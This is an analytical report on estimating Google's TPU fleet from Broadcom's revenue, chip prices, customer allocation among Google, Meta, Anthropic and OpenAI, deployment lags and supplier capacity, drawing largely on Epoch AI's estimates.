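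Compute rose by 36% and the number of chips by 5.3%, so the average chip's compute rose by about 29%. The average cost per chip fell by about 2%. The revised fleet had much more compute for nearly the same money because the v6e delivers about three times as much compute per dollar as the chips it displaced.

The number of chips barely changed because the v6e displaced both a cheaper chip, the v5e, and a more expensive one, the v5p. Moving money from the v5e to the v6e buys fewer chips, while moving it from the v5p buys more. For instance, $1 billion split evenly between the v5e and the v5p buys about 269,000 chips with the compute of 75,000 H100e. Spent on the v6e, it buys 244,000 chips, 9% fewer, with the compute of 226,000 H100e, three times as much.

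Misdating a switch between chip generations by a single quarter can cause a large error. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $1.6 billion on 405,000 v6e chips in the first quarter of 2025. If the factory had still been making the v5e, the same money would have bought more chips, about 608,000, but roughly 255,000 H100e less compute. That difference is more than a tenth of the compute Epoch estimates for all of fiscal 2025. Misdating the switch from the v6e to the v7 would cause a smaller error, because Epoch's prices per H100e for those two chips differ by less than a fifth.

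### What changed in 2026

The latest TPU purchases are harder to price than those of 2025, partly because of memory. According to Statementdog, Thuener said on a September 2026 call that Broadcom's gross margin was being reduced by the growing share of XPUs in its sales and the increasing amount of memory in them. An analyst on the call also asked about rising memory costs.

If Broadcom passes memory on at cost, an estimator who applies a fixed percentage margin to the whole chip will overestimate its price whenever memory becomes more expensive. Suppose memory goes from $15 to $20 per gigabyte. The v7 from the table then costs $5,990 to make, which is $960 more than before. Broadcom adds that $960 to the price, which rises from $11,480 to $12,440, and its margin falls from 56% to 52%. An estimator who keeps the margin at 56% calculates a price of about $13,600 and counts 9% too few chips.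 One who keeps the old price counts 8% too many.

Newer TPUs also make the mix less certain. In its third fiscal quarter, Broadcom delivered large numbers of v7s to Google and Anthropic and began shipping the next generation, the v8i, to Google. It expected to increase shipments of both in the fourth quarter. "One chip at a time" described a supply chain with one buyer, but Broadcom now makes two generations at once because its customers are at different stages. Epoch's two lines no longer fit well either, because Epoch classed the v7 as a training chip, while Tan described both the v7 and the v8i as optimised for running models.

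Epoch AI's price table ends with the v7. The v8i has more memory and bandwidth, so it probably costs more to make. According to MarketBeat, Tan expected XPU prices to rise "very dramatically" as the chips gained more dies, memory and built-in processor cores. He expected the increases to come between generations rather than every quarter. If a v8i sold for $18,000, an estimator who used the v7's price would overcount the chips by 50%. The error in compute would be smaller if the estimator also assumed the v7's speed, since the v8i is probably faster.

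A third problem arises if Broadcom sells whole racks. In December 2025 Tan said that Anthropic had ordered v7 racks for $10 billion and then placed a further $11 billion order. He called it "a real system sale". Spears expected lower margins on it because Broadcom would pass through the cost of other companies' components, according to AlphaStreet. Rack revenue therefore includes payment for parts that Epoch's TPU module price does not cover.

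Nvidia's prices give an idea of the size of the distortion. Its GB200 racks cost $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, while a GPU sold alone costs $30,000 to $40,000. The premium is nearly 30% and includes some networking. With a 30% premium on a $12,000 TPU, $21 billion in orders would pay for about 1.35 million chips, compared with the 1.75 million estimated from the price of the chip alone.

Six months later, Broadcom described its business differently. When an analyst asked in June 2026 about the balance between racks and chips, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips," and Spears agreed, according to MarketBeat. They did not explain what had happened to the rack orders, but the following quarter's accounts support their answer. If Broadcom earned a 58% margin on a $12,000 chip and nothing on $3,600 of other companies' parts, its margin on the rack would be about 44%. The revenue Broadcom added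 that quarter, which included large deliveries to Anthropic, had a margin of about 59%.

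## Whose chips did the supplier sell?

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue but does not break it down by customer. To estimate how many TPUs Google bought, an outsider has to divide that revenue among Google, Meta and Broadcom's other customers, a step called customer allocation.

US accounting rules help only a little in identifying a supplier's customers. A company must report the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total revenue, but it may leave out the customer's name. For Broadcom, that total includes revenue from a large software business. Broadcom's total revenue was $22.2 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to MarketBeat. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) gives $29.6 billion for the third quarter and a forecast of $34.8 billion for the fourth. Those three quarters alone would total $86.6 billion, so a customer could spend more than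 $8 billion on chips in the year and stay below the threshold.

A customer above the threshold may also not be the company that ends up using the chips. Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, but Epoch AI makes little use of these figures because they generally describe direct customers, including server makers. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

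An unnamed customer's share of revenue can still be useful if other evidence points to the buyer. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon disclosed that one customer accounted for 79.1% of its revenue in 2024, and observers widely assume this was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Separate reports say ByteDance bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip that year, which is 80% of the 25,000 that Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold. The two figures support each other if ByteDance was the customer and paid about the same price as other buyers. For Google and Broadcom, the best evidence has come from another customer's filings.

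### Google's share in 2024

Broadcom's two main XPU customers in 2024 were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its payments to Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose large transactions in which their directors have an interest. Meta paid Broadcom about $500 million in 2023 (Deka, 2024, *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023*) and about $987 million in 2024.

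Epoch AI subtracted the 2024 payments from Broadcom's XPU revenue of $8 billion to $8.5 billion. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, or about 88% of the total.

This subtraction probably removes too much. Deka reported that the payments for 2023 covered design and engineering services as well as components, and the components may not all have been XPUs. If none of the $987 million had paid for XPUs, Google's spending would have been the full $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and the estimated number of TPUs would rise by 13% to 14%. Also, Meta reports by calendar year, while Broadcom's fiscal 2024 ended in early November. Meta's payments were growing quickly, so they were probably somewhat below $987 million in Broadcom's fiscal year.

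The estimate of Google's spending could also be too high. If Broadcom had smaller XPU customers that year, the subtraction counts their spending as Google's. For example, $400 million from them would make the estimate about 6% too high.

### Google's share in 2025

Meta had not yet published its payments for 2025 when Epoch AI built its TPU model, so Epoch estimated Google's spending in other ways.

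One way to estimate Google's 2025 payments to Broadcom is to assume they grew as fast as Google's capital expenditure, which rose by roughly 75% that year, to about $92 billion. Applying that growth to the 2024 estimate gives $12 billion to $13 billion. However, Broadcom's XPU revenue from all customers was only about $13 billion, so the top of this range leaves no revenue to attribute to Meta.

Google's capital expenditure is a loose guide to its TPU spending because TPUs make up so little of it, about 13% if they cost $12 billion. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, networking, ordinary servers and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024 and 9% in 2025, which implies that its spending on Nvidia hardware doubled from roughly $9 billion to $18 billion. If Google had moved $3 billion of that to TPUs, its capital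 expenditure would have been the same, but its TPU spending would have been a quarter higher.

Analysts' estimates are more direct, and Epoch AI relies on them for Google's 90% share and the $11 billion to $13 billion range. But outsiders cannot check how the analysts arrived at these figures.

The bank HSBC estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Since Broadcom was expanding its work for other customers that year, Epoch AI reasoned that Google's share in 2025 must have been higher, perhaps 85% or more. HSBC's estimate supports adjusting the share upward but doesn't establish by how much, since a 2025 share of 80% would be as consistent with it as 90%.

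Meta's payments for 2025, published in April 2026, allow the same subtraction for that year. GMT8 Press' *Meta paid $15.6 billion to Broadcom last year* (2026) puts them at about $2.3 billion, and the $15.6 billion in its headline is probably the same sum in yuan. This short news item is not a strong source, since it also says that Tan was joining Meta's board when he was leaving it. If the figure is right, subtracting all of it from XPU revenue leaves $10.7 billion for Google, or 82% of the total.

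| Method for 2025 | Google's spending | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capital expenditure | $12 billion to $13 billion | 92% to 100% |
| Analysts' share | $11.7 billion | 90% |
| HSBC's 2026 share, adjusted upwards | $11 billion or more | 85% or more |
| Subtracting all of Meta's payments | $10.7 billion | 82% |

The 82% share for Google in the last row is probably too low. Meta's $2.3 billion covers design and engineering services as well as components bought directly or indirectly, and part of it falls in the last two months of 2025, after Broadcom's fiscal year ended. A 90% share for Google leaves $1.3 billion for all other XPU customers, which is plausible if a little over half of Meta's payments were for XPUs and nobody else bought many. If Google's share was 82%, Epoch's estimate of 2.7 million TPUs for fiscal 2025 should be about 230,000 lower.

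This source of evidence is about to end. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) records that Tan retired from Meta's board on 27 May 2026. Meta may still have to report its payments for 2026, because Tan was a director for part of the year, but it will not have to report later payments on his account. The later payments are likely to be much larger. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reports that Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity from chips developed with Broadcom when the companies announced his departure.

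### More customers in 2026

Broadcom had AI revenue of $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 2 August and is the latest quarter it has reported. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Results Put AI Demand and Capacity to the Test* (2026) gave 9 December as the expected date of the fourth-quarter report.

The revenue now comes from several large AI companies. According to CRN, Broadcom began shipping a chip called Jalapeno to OpenAI in the third quarter. Wheatley reported that Tan also expected production shipments of MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Anthropic buys Google's TPUs from Broadcom.

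Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and to remain so in 2028. He also expects OpenAI to become the second largest as it deploys more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeno and its successor. Google's share must be below half if one customer buys more than Google does, and below a third if two do. In the second case, an estimator who still used Google's 90% share from 2025 would overstate its purchases by a factor of at least 2.7.

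Anthropic's purchases are also TPUs, so TPUs' share of Broadcom's XPU revenue need not fall to a third. From 2026, an estimator therefore needs two percentages instead of one: the share of XPU revenue that comes from TPUs, and the share of those TPUs that Google buys.

Some of Google's TPUs may also be missing from Broadcom's revenue altogether, now that Google is using more suppliers. Press reports have named the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as a second design partner. If a fraction *m* of Google's TPUs comes from a second supplier, then

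Google's TPUs = TPUs bought from Broadcom ÷ (1 − *m*)

If a tenth of the chips come from elsewhere, the true total is 11% higher than the Broadcom count, and if a quarter do, it is 33% higher.

Adding MediaTek's revenue might not solve the problem. If Google bought the wafers and memory itself and paid MediaTek only for design work, MediaTek would earn much less per chip than Broadcom does. Dividing MediaTek's revenue by Broadcom's price per chip would then greatly underestimate the number of chips.

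### An estimate for early 2026

Epoch AI made an estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as part of its work on chip components. It needed the figure because chips sold early in 2026 had used memory and packaging capacity in late 2025.

The calculation starts from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter, which ran from February to early May. Management expected networking to make up about 40% of this, up from a third in the previous quarter. That left 60% for XPUs, and Epoch AI assumed that Google's TPUs accounted for 85% of XPU revenue:

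$10.7 billion × 60% × 85% = $5.46 billion

Epoch's model then converted the revenue into a median estimate of about 441,000 TPUs for January to March 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. The median includes 310,000 v7 chips and 131,000 v6e chips. The interval for the v6e runs from 29,000 to 229,000, because it was unclear how quickly production was moving to the v7.

Dividing the revenue by the chip count gives $12,400 per chip, which is more than Epoch's median price for a v7 and three times its price for a v6e. The result is high partly because the two figures cover different months. January fell in Broadcom's first fiscal quarter, when its sales were lower. Spreading each fiscal quarter's revenue evenly over its days gives about $5.2 billion for January to March, which would buy about 540,000 chips at Epoch's median prices and the same mix. That count is within Epoch's interval,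 and higher prices in its simulation could account for the remaining difference.

Broadcom's actual AI revenue for the quarter was $10.8 billion, according to MarketBeat, so using a forecast made a difference of only 1%. The XPU share matters more, since raising it from 60% to 70% would raise Epoch's estimate from 441,000 to about 515,000 chips. Tan expected networking to settle closer to 30% of AI revenue, according to MarketBeat, and the XPU share rose to 73% in the following quarter.

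The 85% is an assumption, and the estimated number of TPUs changes in proportion to it. The table keeps the rest of Epoch AI's calculation the same and applies each share to the whole period.

| Google's share of XPU revenue | Revenue from Google | Estimated TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Epoch AI) | $5.46 billion | 441,000 |
| 78% (HSBC, for all of 2026) | $5.01 billion | 405,000 |
| 70% | $4.49 billion | 363,000 |
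| 60% | $3.85 billion | 311,000 |
| 50% | $3.21 billion | 259,000 |

Google's share would have to fall to about 50% for the median to drop to the bottom of Epoch's published interval. But a lower share would also lower the whole interval, which at 60% would run from about 184,000 to 443,000.

For early 2026, 85% is a reasonable estimate of the share of XPU revenue that came from TPUs, because OpenAI's chips did not start shipping until later in the year. It is a less reliable estimate of the share that came from sales to Google, since Anthropic may already have been receiving TPUs. Epoch AI did not need to distinguish the two for its components dataset, because a TPU uses the same memory and packaging capacity whoever buys it.

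### How many TPUs went to Anthropic?

A table of who owns the world's AI chips has to separate Broadcom's TPU sales by buyer. Epoch AI credited all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google because it assumed that Broadcom had delivered few or none directly to Anthropic by then. In December 2025, Broadcom's executives mentioned Anthropic's orders but not deliveries.

In March 2026 Tan said that Broadcom was "off to a very good start" on 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI converts the power into chips by assuming that each v7 needs about 1,700 watts, including the chip itself and its share of the other computing equipment:

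1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts per chip ≈ 590,000 chips

The rounded figure of 600,000 chips is equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. Some analysts forecast that more than 4 million TPUs would be produced in 2026. Google received roughly 2 million a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic would own 10% to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026.

The number of chips depends on what Tan's gigawatt covers. If it covered only the chips' own power, at 960 watts each, there would be about 1.04 million chips. If it covered the whole data centre, including cooling, there would be fewer than 590,000. For example, with 20% added for cooling and other overheads, there would be about 490,000.

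Deliveries in early 2026 are harder to estimate. Epoch AI reasons that they would have started slowly, so a quarter of the year's total, or 250 megawatts, is a loose upper limit for January through March. That would be about 147,000 chips. If Broadcom delivered that many, a third of the 441,000 TPUs estimated for those months went to Anthropic, and Google received only 294,000.

Anthropic's $21 billion of orders for v7s would buy 1.75 million chips at Epoch's median price, and those chips would need about 3 gigawatts. If the orders were for only 600,000 chips, each would cost $35,000, almost three times the median price. The orders may have included other rack equipment, or they may cover more than the 1 gigawatt planned for 2026.

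Broadcom's accounts suggest that at least some of the $21 billion falls outside fiscal 2026. The company expects AI revenue of about $58 billion for the year, according to CRN. XPU revenue would be around $40 billion of that, based on the quarterly XPU shares Broadcom gave and assuming about 73% for the fourth quarter. If Anthropic accounted for $21 billion of the XPU revenue, it would already be Broadcom's largest XPU customer, but Tan does not expect that until 2027. At $12,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $7.2 billion, or about 18% of the year's XPU revenue. Tan also repeated the plan for 1 gigawatt of v7s in September 2026. The estimate based on power is therefore the better guide to deliveries in 2026.

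Broadcom plans to deliver another 5 gigawatts of chips to Anthropic in 2027, this time the newer v8i. If a v8i needed as much power as a v7, that would be about 2.9 million chips, more than all the TPUs Epoch estimates Google bought in fiscal 2025.

Even an exact list of Broadcom's customers might not identify who owns the chips. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs to other cloud companies as well as to Anthropic. If Google bought chips from Broadcom and resold them, Broadcom's revenue would come from Google, but another company would own the chips. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance computing infrastructure for Anthropic and OpenAI, and an initial $35 billion for Anthropic's 1 gigawatt was in place in June 2026, according to CRN. In arrangements like this, a financing company can legally own the hardware that the AI developer uses.

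### Counting the same chip twice, or not at all

Suppose that suppliers deliver 4 million TPUs in a year. Google buys 3 million from Broadcom and 400,000 from a second supplier, while Anthropic buys 600,000 from Broadcom. These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the choice of method changes the estimate.

| Method | Google | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 3.4 million | 0.6 million | 4.0 million |
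| Credit all of Broadcom's TPUs to Google | 3.6 million | none | 3.6 million |
| Do the same, then add Anthropic's orders | 3.6 million | 0.6 million | 4.2 million |
| Split Broadcom's TPUs between the two buyers | 3.0 million | 0.6 million | 3.6 million |

In the third row, Broadcom's TPU revenue already includes Anthropic's 600,000 chips, so an estimator who credits all of that revenue to Google and then adds Anthropic's orders counts those chips twice. This can easily happen when the Google figure comes from supplier revenue and the Anthropic figure comes from an announcement that gives capacity in gigawatts.

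In the last row, the estimator correctly subtracts Anthropic's chips from Google's but leaves out the second supplier, so the estimate for Google is 400,000 chips too low. Crediting all of Broadcom's TPUs to Google gives an estimate only 200,000 too high, because Anthropic's extra chips and the second supplier's missing chips partly cancel out. Correcting only one of these errors can therefore make the estimate for Google worse.

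## How long is it before a chip that has been sold is running?

Dividing Broadcom's revenue among its customers gives, at best, the number of chips each customer has bought. Many of those chips are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 but had only 3.42 million running. The other 1.56 million, about as much compute as Epoch attributes to Google DeepMind, were in storage, in transit or awaiting installation.

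Nobody outside Google has counted the chips it has bought but is not yet running, so Epoch estimates the number. It assumes that a chip starts running between 1.5 and 6 months after it is sold, and combines this delay, the deployment lag, with the growth of Google's purchases.

### From wafer to working chip

Chips also spend weeks in production before the sale. The table shows the manufacturing times that Epoch AI uses for its dataset on chip components. These times come from general industry sources, and Epoch applies the same ones to Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. The last row is the assumed deployment lag, converted from quarters to weeks.

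| Step | Time relative to the sale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC finishes the logic wafer | 10 weeks before | 8 to 14 weeks |
| The memory goes into the package | 8 weeks before | 8 to 16 weeks |
| The chip enters packaging | 8 weeks before | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Broadcom delivers the chip and records revenue | | |
| The chip starts work in a data centre | 13 weeks after | 6.5 to 26 weeks |

On the central figures, about 23 weeks pass between the finished wafer and the working chip, not counting the time TSMC needs to make the wafer.

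For a TPU that Broadcom delivered on 15 August 2026, TSMC would have finished the logic around 6 June and begun packaging around 20 June. With a deployment lag of one quarter, the chip would have started running in mid-November. Broadcom's accounts for the quarter that includes the sale are due on 9 December, so the chip would probably be running before outsiders learned of the revenue.

Manufacturing lags come before the sale, so they do not change an estimate that starts from revenue. They matter when comparing chip sales with wafer or memory output in the same quarter. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, only the chips sold in the last three weeks contain logic that TSMC finished in that quarter. Epoch therefore assigns 3/13 of the logic, or 23%, to the quarter of the sale and the rest to the quarter before. For memory and packaging, which have an eight-week lag, it rounds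 the split to one third and two thirds.

A chip may count as sold when it is delivered to a server assembler, so the deployment lag can include the time the assembler takes to build the server and ship it. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't account for that time. Nvidia's statements about its sales to hyperscalers probably also include chips that are still with an assembler, so Epoch AI warns that it may overestimate the hyperscalers' purchases in any one quarter.

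Companies' own chip counts can be just as unclear about timing. In February 2026, Amazon said 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean they had arrived or were already running.

### Matching fiscal quarters to the calendar

Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about two months before the matching calendar quarters, and Nvidia uses a different fiscal calendar. Broadcom's fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 covered almost the same three months as Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026, so adding the two companies' fourth quarters would combine revenue from different parts of the year.

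Epoch AI avoids this by spreading sales evenly over each fiscal quarter. The calendar quarter from October to December 2025 contains the last 33 days of one 91-day fiscal quarter and the first 59 days of the next:

calendar Q4 2025 = (33/91 × fiscal Q4 2025) + (59/91 × fiscal Q1 2026)

Suppose Broadcom sold 100,000 chips in the earlier fiscal quarter and 150,000 in the later one. The formula gives 36,000 + 97,000, or about 133,000 chips for the calendar quarter.

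The method assumes constant daily sales, so when sales are growing it dates some of them too early. If daily sales in the example rose smoothly, Broadcom would have sold about 90,000 chips between 3 November and 31 December. The formula gives 97,000 because it counts some January sales as November or December sales. The estimated stock at the end of December would therefore be 7,000 chips too high, or about four days' sales, which is a small error compared with a deployment lag of several weeks.

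The error can be larger for a single chip generation. If a new TPU enters production in the last month of a fiscal quarter, spreading sales evenly over the quarter puts two thirds of its first sales in months before any were made. Epoch AI has converted its published tables to calendar quarters, but its models still produce fiscal-quarter results first. Anyone who compares the tables with the model code, or with an older copy of the data, has to check whether each uses fiscal or calendar quarters.

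### Calculating the share that is running

Suppose a company's stock of chips grows by a factor *g* every quarter, and each chip starts work *L* quarters after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones the company already owned *L* quarters ago. The stock was smaller at that time by a factor of *g* to the power *L*, so

operational share = g^(−L)

Alphabet's stock grew from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later, a factor of 3.66. The fourth root of 3.66 is 1.383, so the stock grew by about 38% a quarter. The formula then gives:

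- for a lag of half a quarter, 1.383^(−0.5) = 85%, or 4.2 million H100e running
- for a lag of one quarter, 1.383^(−1) = 72%, or 3.6 million
- for a lag of two quarters, 1.383^(−2) = 52%, or 2.6 million

Epoch AI's own estimate of the share is 69%, with a 90% interval from 55% to 87%. The lower and upper ends are slightly above the results for delays of two quarters and half a quarter, respectively, as one would expect if Google's stock grew a little more slowly late in 2025 than over the full year.

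Epoch's median is nevertheless lower than the 72% for a one-quarter lag because Epoch treats the share, like TPU prices, as lognormal. This puts the median at √(0.55 × 0.87) = 0.69. Applying the formula to a median lag of one quarter would have given about 180,000 more H100e in operation, a difference of 5%.

The lag between a chip's sale and its operation adds more uncertainty than the number of chips does. Epoch's interval for Alphabet's owned compute runs from 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e, a factor of about 1.17 on either side of the middle. For the share that is operational, the factor is 1.26. Together they put the operational fleet between 2.62 million and 4.55 million H100e. Most of that range would remain even if Google's purchases were known exactly.

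The lag affects growth rates much less. Epoch estimates that 71% of Alphabet's compute, or 960,000 H100e, was running at the end of 2024. On that estimate, the operational fleet grew 3.6-fold in 2025, almost the same as the owned fleet, because a steady lag delays growth without slowing it.

### Why growth makes the same lag matter more

The faster a company's fleet grows, the larger the share of its chips that were bought recently and are not yet installed. A company that had stopped expanding would have nearly all its chips running, however long installation took. The table applies the formula to four growth rates.

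| Fleet | Growth in a year | Lag of 0.5 quarters | Lag of 1 quarter | Lag of 2 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.0× | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| World trend | 2.5× | 89% | 80% | 63% |
| Meta, 2025 | 2.8× | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 3.7× | 85% | 72% | 52% |

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. A one-quarter lag between sale and operation would then mean that 80% of the compute sold is running, which agrees with Epoch's estimate that 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes the same range of lags for Meta and Alphabet, but gives Meta a higher operational share, 75%, because Meta's fleet grew more slowly.

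The amount of compute that has been sold but is not yet running rises with sales, even if installation takes no longer than before. With a one-quarter lag, none of the TPUs sold in a quarter are running when it ends. Based on shipment estimates by Somala and You, those TPUs would have amounted to about 1 million H100e at the end of June 2026 and 2 million at the end of September, including both Google's and Anthropic's chips.

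The lag can also distort comparisons between companies. Epoch AI counts chips sold for most owners, but for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it mostly counts chips already running. That gave xAI about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Alphabet nine times as much. Counting only the chips Alphabet was running lowers the ratio to about six.

### The evidence on deployment lags

Epoch AI acknowledges that systematic data on deployment lags are lacking, and the gap is widest for TPUs. Epoch's examples all involve Nvidia hardware, but it applies the same estimated lag, half a quarter to two quarters, to Google's TPUs. Google might be faster than other companies because it plans its chips and data centres together, but joint planning would not help if a building or its power supply was late.

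The best-documented case is CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Its presentations for the first two quarters of 2025 showed a lag of three months between buying GPUs and earning money from them. Product launch dates are consistent with that lag. Nvidia first recorded substantial revenue from its B200 chip in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave made systems with that chip generally available in February 2025. Nvidia began selling the B300 in the second quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave deployed it in July.

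By the end of 2025 CoreWeave appeared to be much faster. Its management said it had installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips "within weeks of receiving access to the requisite data center infrastructure". Those weeks are counted from the day the data centre was ready. CoreWeave had reported delays in the previous quarter, and any chips that arrived during them would have waited longer than a few weeks.

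Epoch AI shortened the lag it assumes between sale and operation for CoreWeave's chips from one quarter to 0.8 quarters in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, in the fourth, partly because leaving chips idle is expensive. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the fourth quarter. If all of that went to B200s, which need about 2,080 watts each with their share of the surrounding equipment, it would power 125,000 chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, a company that bought them a quarter before it could run them would have $3.75 billion to $5 billion of idle hardware.

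This argument also applies to Google, but it is weaker because a TPU costs Google much less than a B200 costs CoreWeave. If Google's lag had also been 0.4 quarters, about 88% of its compute, or 4.4 million H100e, would have been running at the end of 2025. That is almost a million more than Epoch's median.

Other evidence suggests longer lags. In early 2025, many cloud companies reportedly could not use their racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after receiving them because the racks overheated. Epoch concludes that an unusually low share of the chips sold was running in the first half of that year. Google was exposed to the problem because it had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, although companies cancelled or postponed some of their orders. Epoch knows of no comparable trouble with the GB300, the next version.

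The most recent evidence about Broadcom's own customers is from September 2026, when analysts asked Hock Tan why the company's sales forecast was so cautious. According to CRN, Tan replied that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but had to consider whether customers could deploy the chips on time. He mentioned delays in constructing data centre buildings and shortages of memory that Broadcom does not supply. He presumably meant memory for the servers around the chips, since a TPU comes with its own.

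If Broadcom plans its deliveries around its customers' building sites, fewer TPUs will sit in storage and the lag will stay short. But Tan, who expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips over the next two years, said customers would not necessarily have deployed all 30 gigawatts of them by the end. If Broadcom shipped them evenly over eight quarters, it would ship 3.75 gigawatts a quarter. A one-quarter lag would then leave 3.75 gigawatts waiting at the end of the period, or more if sales were rising.

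Companies that cannot install their chips eventually stop buying more, so Epoch reasons that continued healthy sales make a severe installation bottleneck in the recent past unlikely. This indirect check is weakest when chips are scarce, because customers may then buy early to secure supply. It also comes too late to help with an estimate for the current quarter.

### When lags vary from chip to chip

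A single average hides the difference between chips that go straight into a data centre and chips that wait. Epoch AI illustrates this with an extreme case in which two thirds of all chips spend a year in storage and the rest start work almost at once. With Alphabet's figures for 2025, the calculation is

(1/3 × 4.98 million) + (2/3 × 1.36 million) = 2.57 million H100e running

The first term is the one third of all purchased chips that Alphabet installed immediately. The second is the other two thirds, of which only the chips bought by the end of 2024 have left storage.

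Applying the typical chip's one-year wait to the whole fleet gives 1.36 million H100e, barely half the true figure. Applying the average wait of eight months gives 2.1 million, which is closer but still too low. In a growing fleet the most recent purchases are the largest, so installing a third of them immediately adds more compute than the longer wait for the others removes. Using the average lag therefore underestimates the running fleet whenever lags vary and the fleet is growing steadily.

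When the lags differ less, using the average causes only a small error, far smaller than the error from not knowing the average itself. If half of Alphabet's chips took half a quarter to start running and the other half took two quarters, 69% of its compute would be running. Using the average lag of 1.25 quarters gives 67%, which underestimates the running compute by about 100,000 H100e.

Lags can also differ between chip generations, which changes the kind of compute that is running as well as the amount. The GB200 racks that overheated held Nvidia's most powerful chips at the time, so the working fleet was older and slower than the purchased one. A longer lag has this effect even when it is the same for every chip, because the newest chips start last. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's compute, which starts from electrical power, allows for this. The uncertain lag changes the estimated compute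 per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, because it determines how many of OpenAI's chips were from the newer Blackwell generation. The same uncertainty affects estimates of Google's fleet whenever TPU production moves to a faster chip.

### Chips that no longer run

Retirements and failures make the running fleet smaller than the formula predicts, which is the opposite of the effect of varying lags. Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals but considers the error small, since AI chips generally last several years and older ones make up little of the stock. Elsewhere it estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years.

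Google's growth supports this view. If its fleet grew as fast in 2024 as it did in 2025, chips bought before 2024 made up about 7% of its compute at the end of 2025. Even if Google had switched off all of them, the resulting error would be much smaller than the uncertainty about the deployment lag.

Companies sometimes retire chips early to free their power for newer ones. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs during 2023, which would have released around 5 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 3,400 H100s, compared with the 44,200 that Epoch estimates CoreWeave added that year.

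Failures can be estimated in a similar way. If purchases grow at a continuous rate *k* per year and a fraction *f* of the working chips break down each year without being replaced, then

surviving share = k ÷ (k + f)

For Alphabet in 2025, *k* is the natural logarithm of 3.66, or 1.30. A failure rate of 5% a year, chosen only for illustration, would leave 96% of the chips working. The loss is less than 5% because the fleet is growing so fast that the average chip is only about nine months old.

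As growth slows, the delay before chips are running matters less and chip failures matter more. If Google's fleet grew by only 50% a year for long enough, a three-month lag would keep 10% of the chips out of service at any time, compared with 28% at the growth rate of 2025. The average chip would be about two and a half years old, and the same failure rate would have removed 11% of the fleet instead of 4%. An estimator would then need to know as much about how long TPUs last as about how quickly Google installs them.

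## What do foundries, memory makers and server assemblers add?

TSMC, the memory makers and the server assemblers also earn money from each TPU, so their accounts can help check a count based on Broadcom's revenue. If these companies could not have supplied enough for that many chips, the count is too high.

Epoch AI built its dataset of chip components partly to check its sales estimates in this way. The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon for 2024 and 2025. It compares the wafers, packaging and memory those chips would have needed with world production.

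### What the suppliers could make

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by manufacturing process, so Epoch AI can estimate the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by a price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for such advanced chips, so world output was about 445,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's own output that quarter at 385,000. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 are all somewhat lower than Epoch's, perhaps because $20,000 was too low a price in some quarters.

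TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch interpolates linearly between the year-end figures that analysts report. Those figures are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch measures supply in dollars. Micron, one of the three main makers, put the world market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate the market in a single quarter, Epoch divides a maker's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, revenue of $2 billion and a share of 20% imply a market of $10 billion. If the share were actually 22%, the market would be $9.1 billion. The shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, and the makers do not report their HBM revenue consistently.

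Epoch then converts each chip count into the components it required. For packaging, the formula is

wafers used = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

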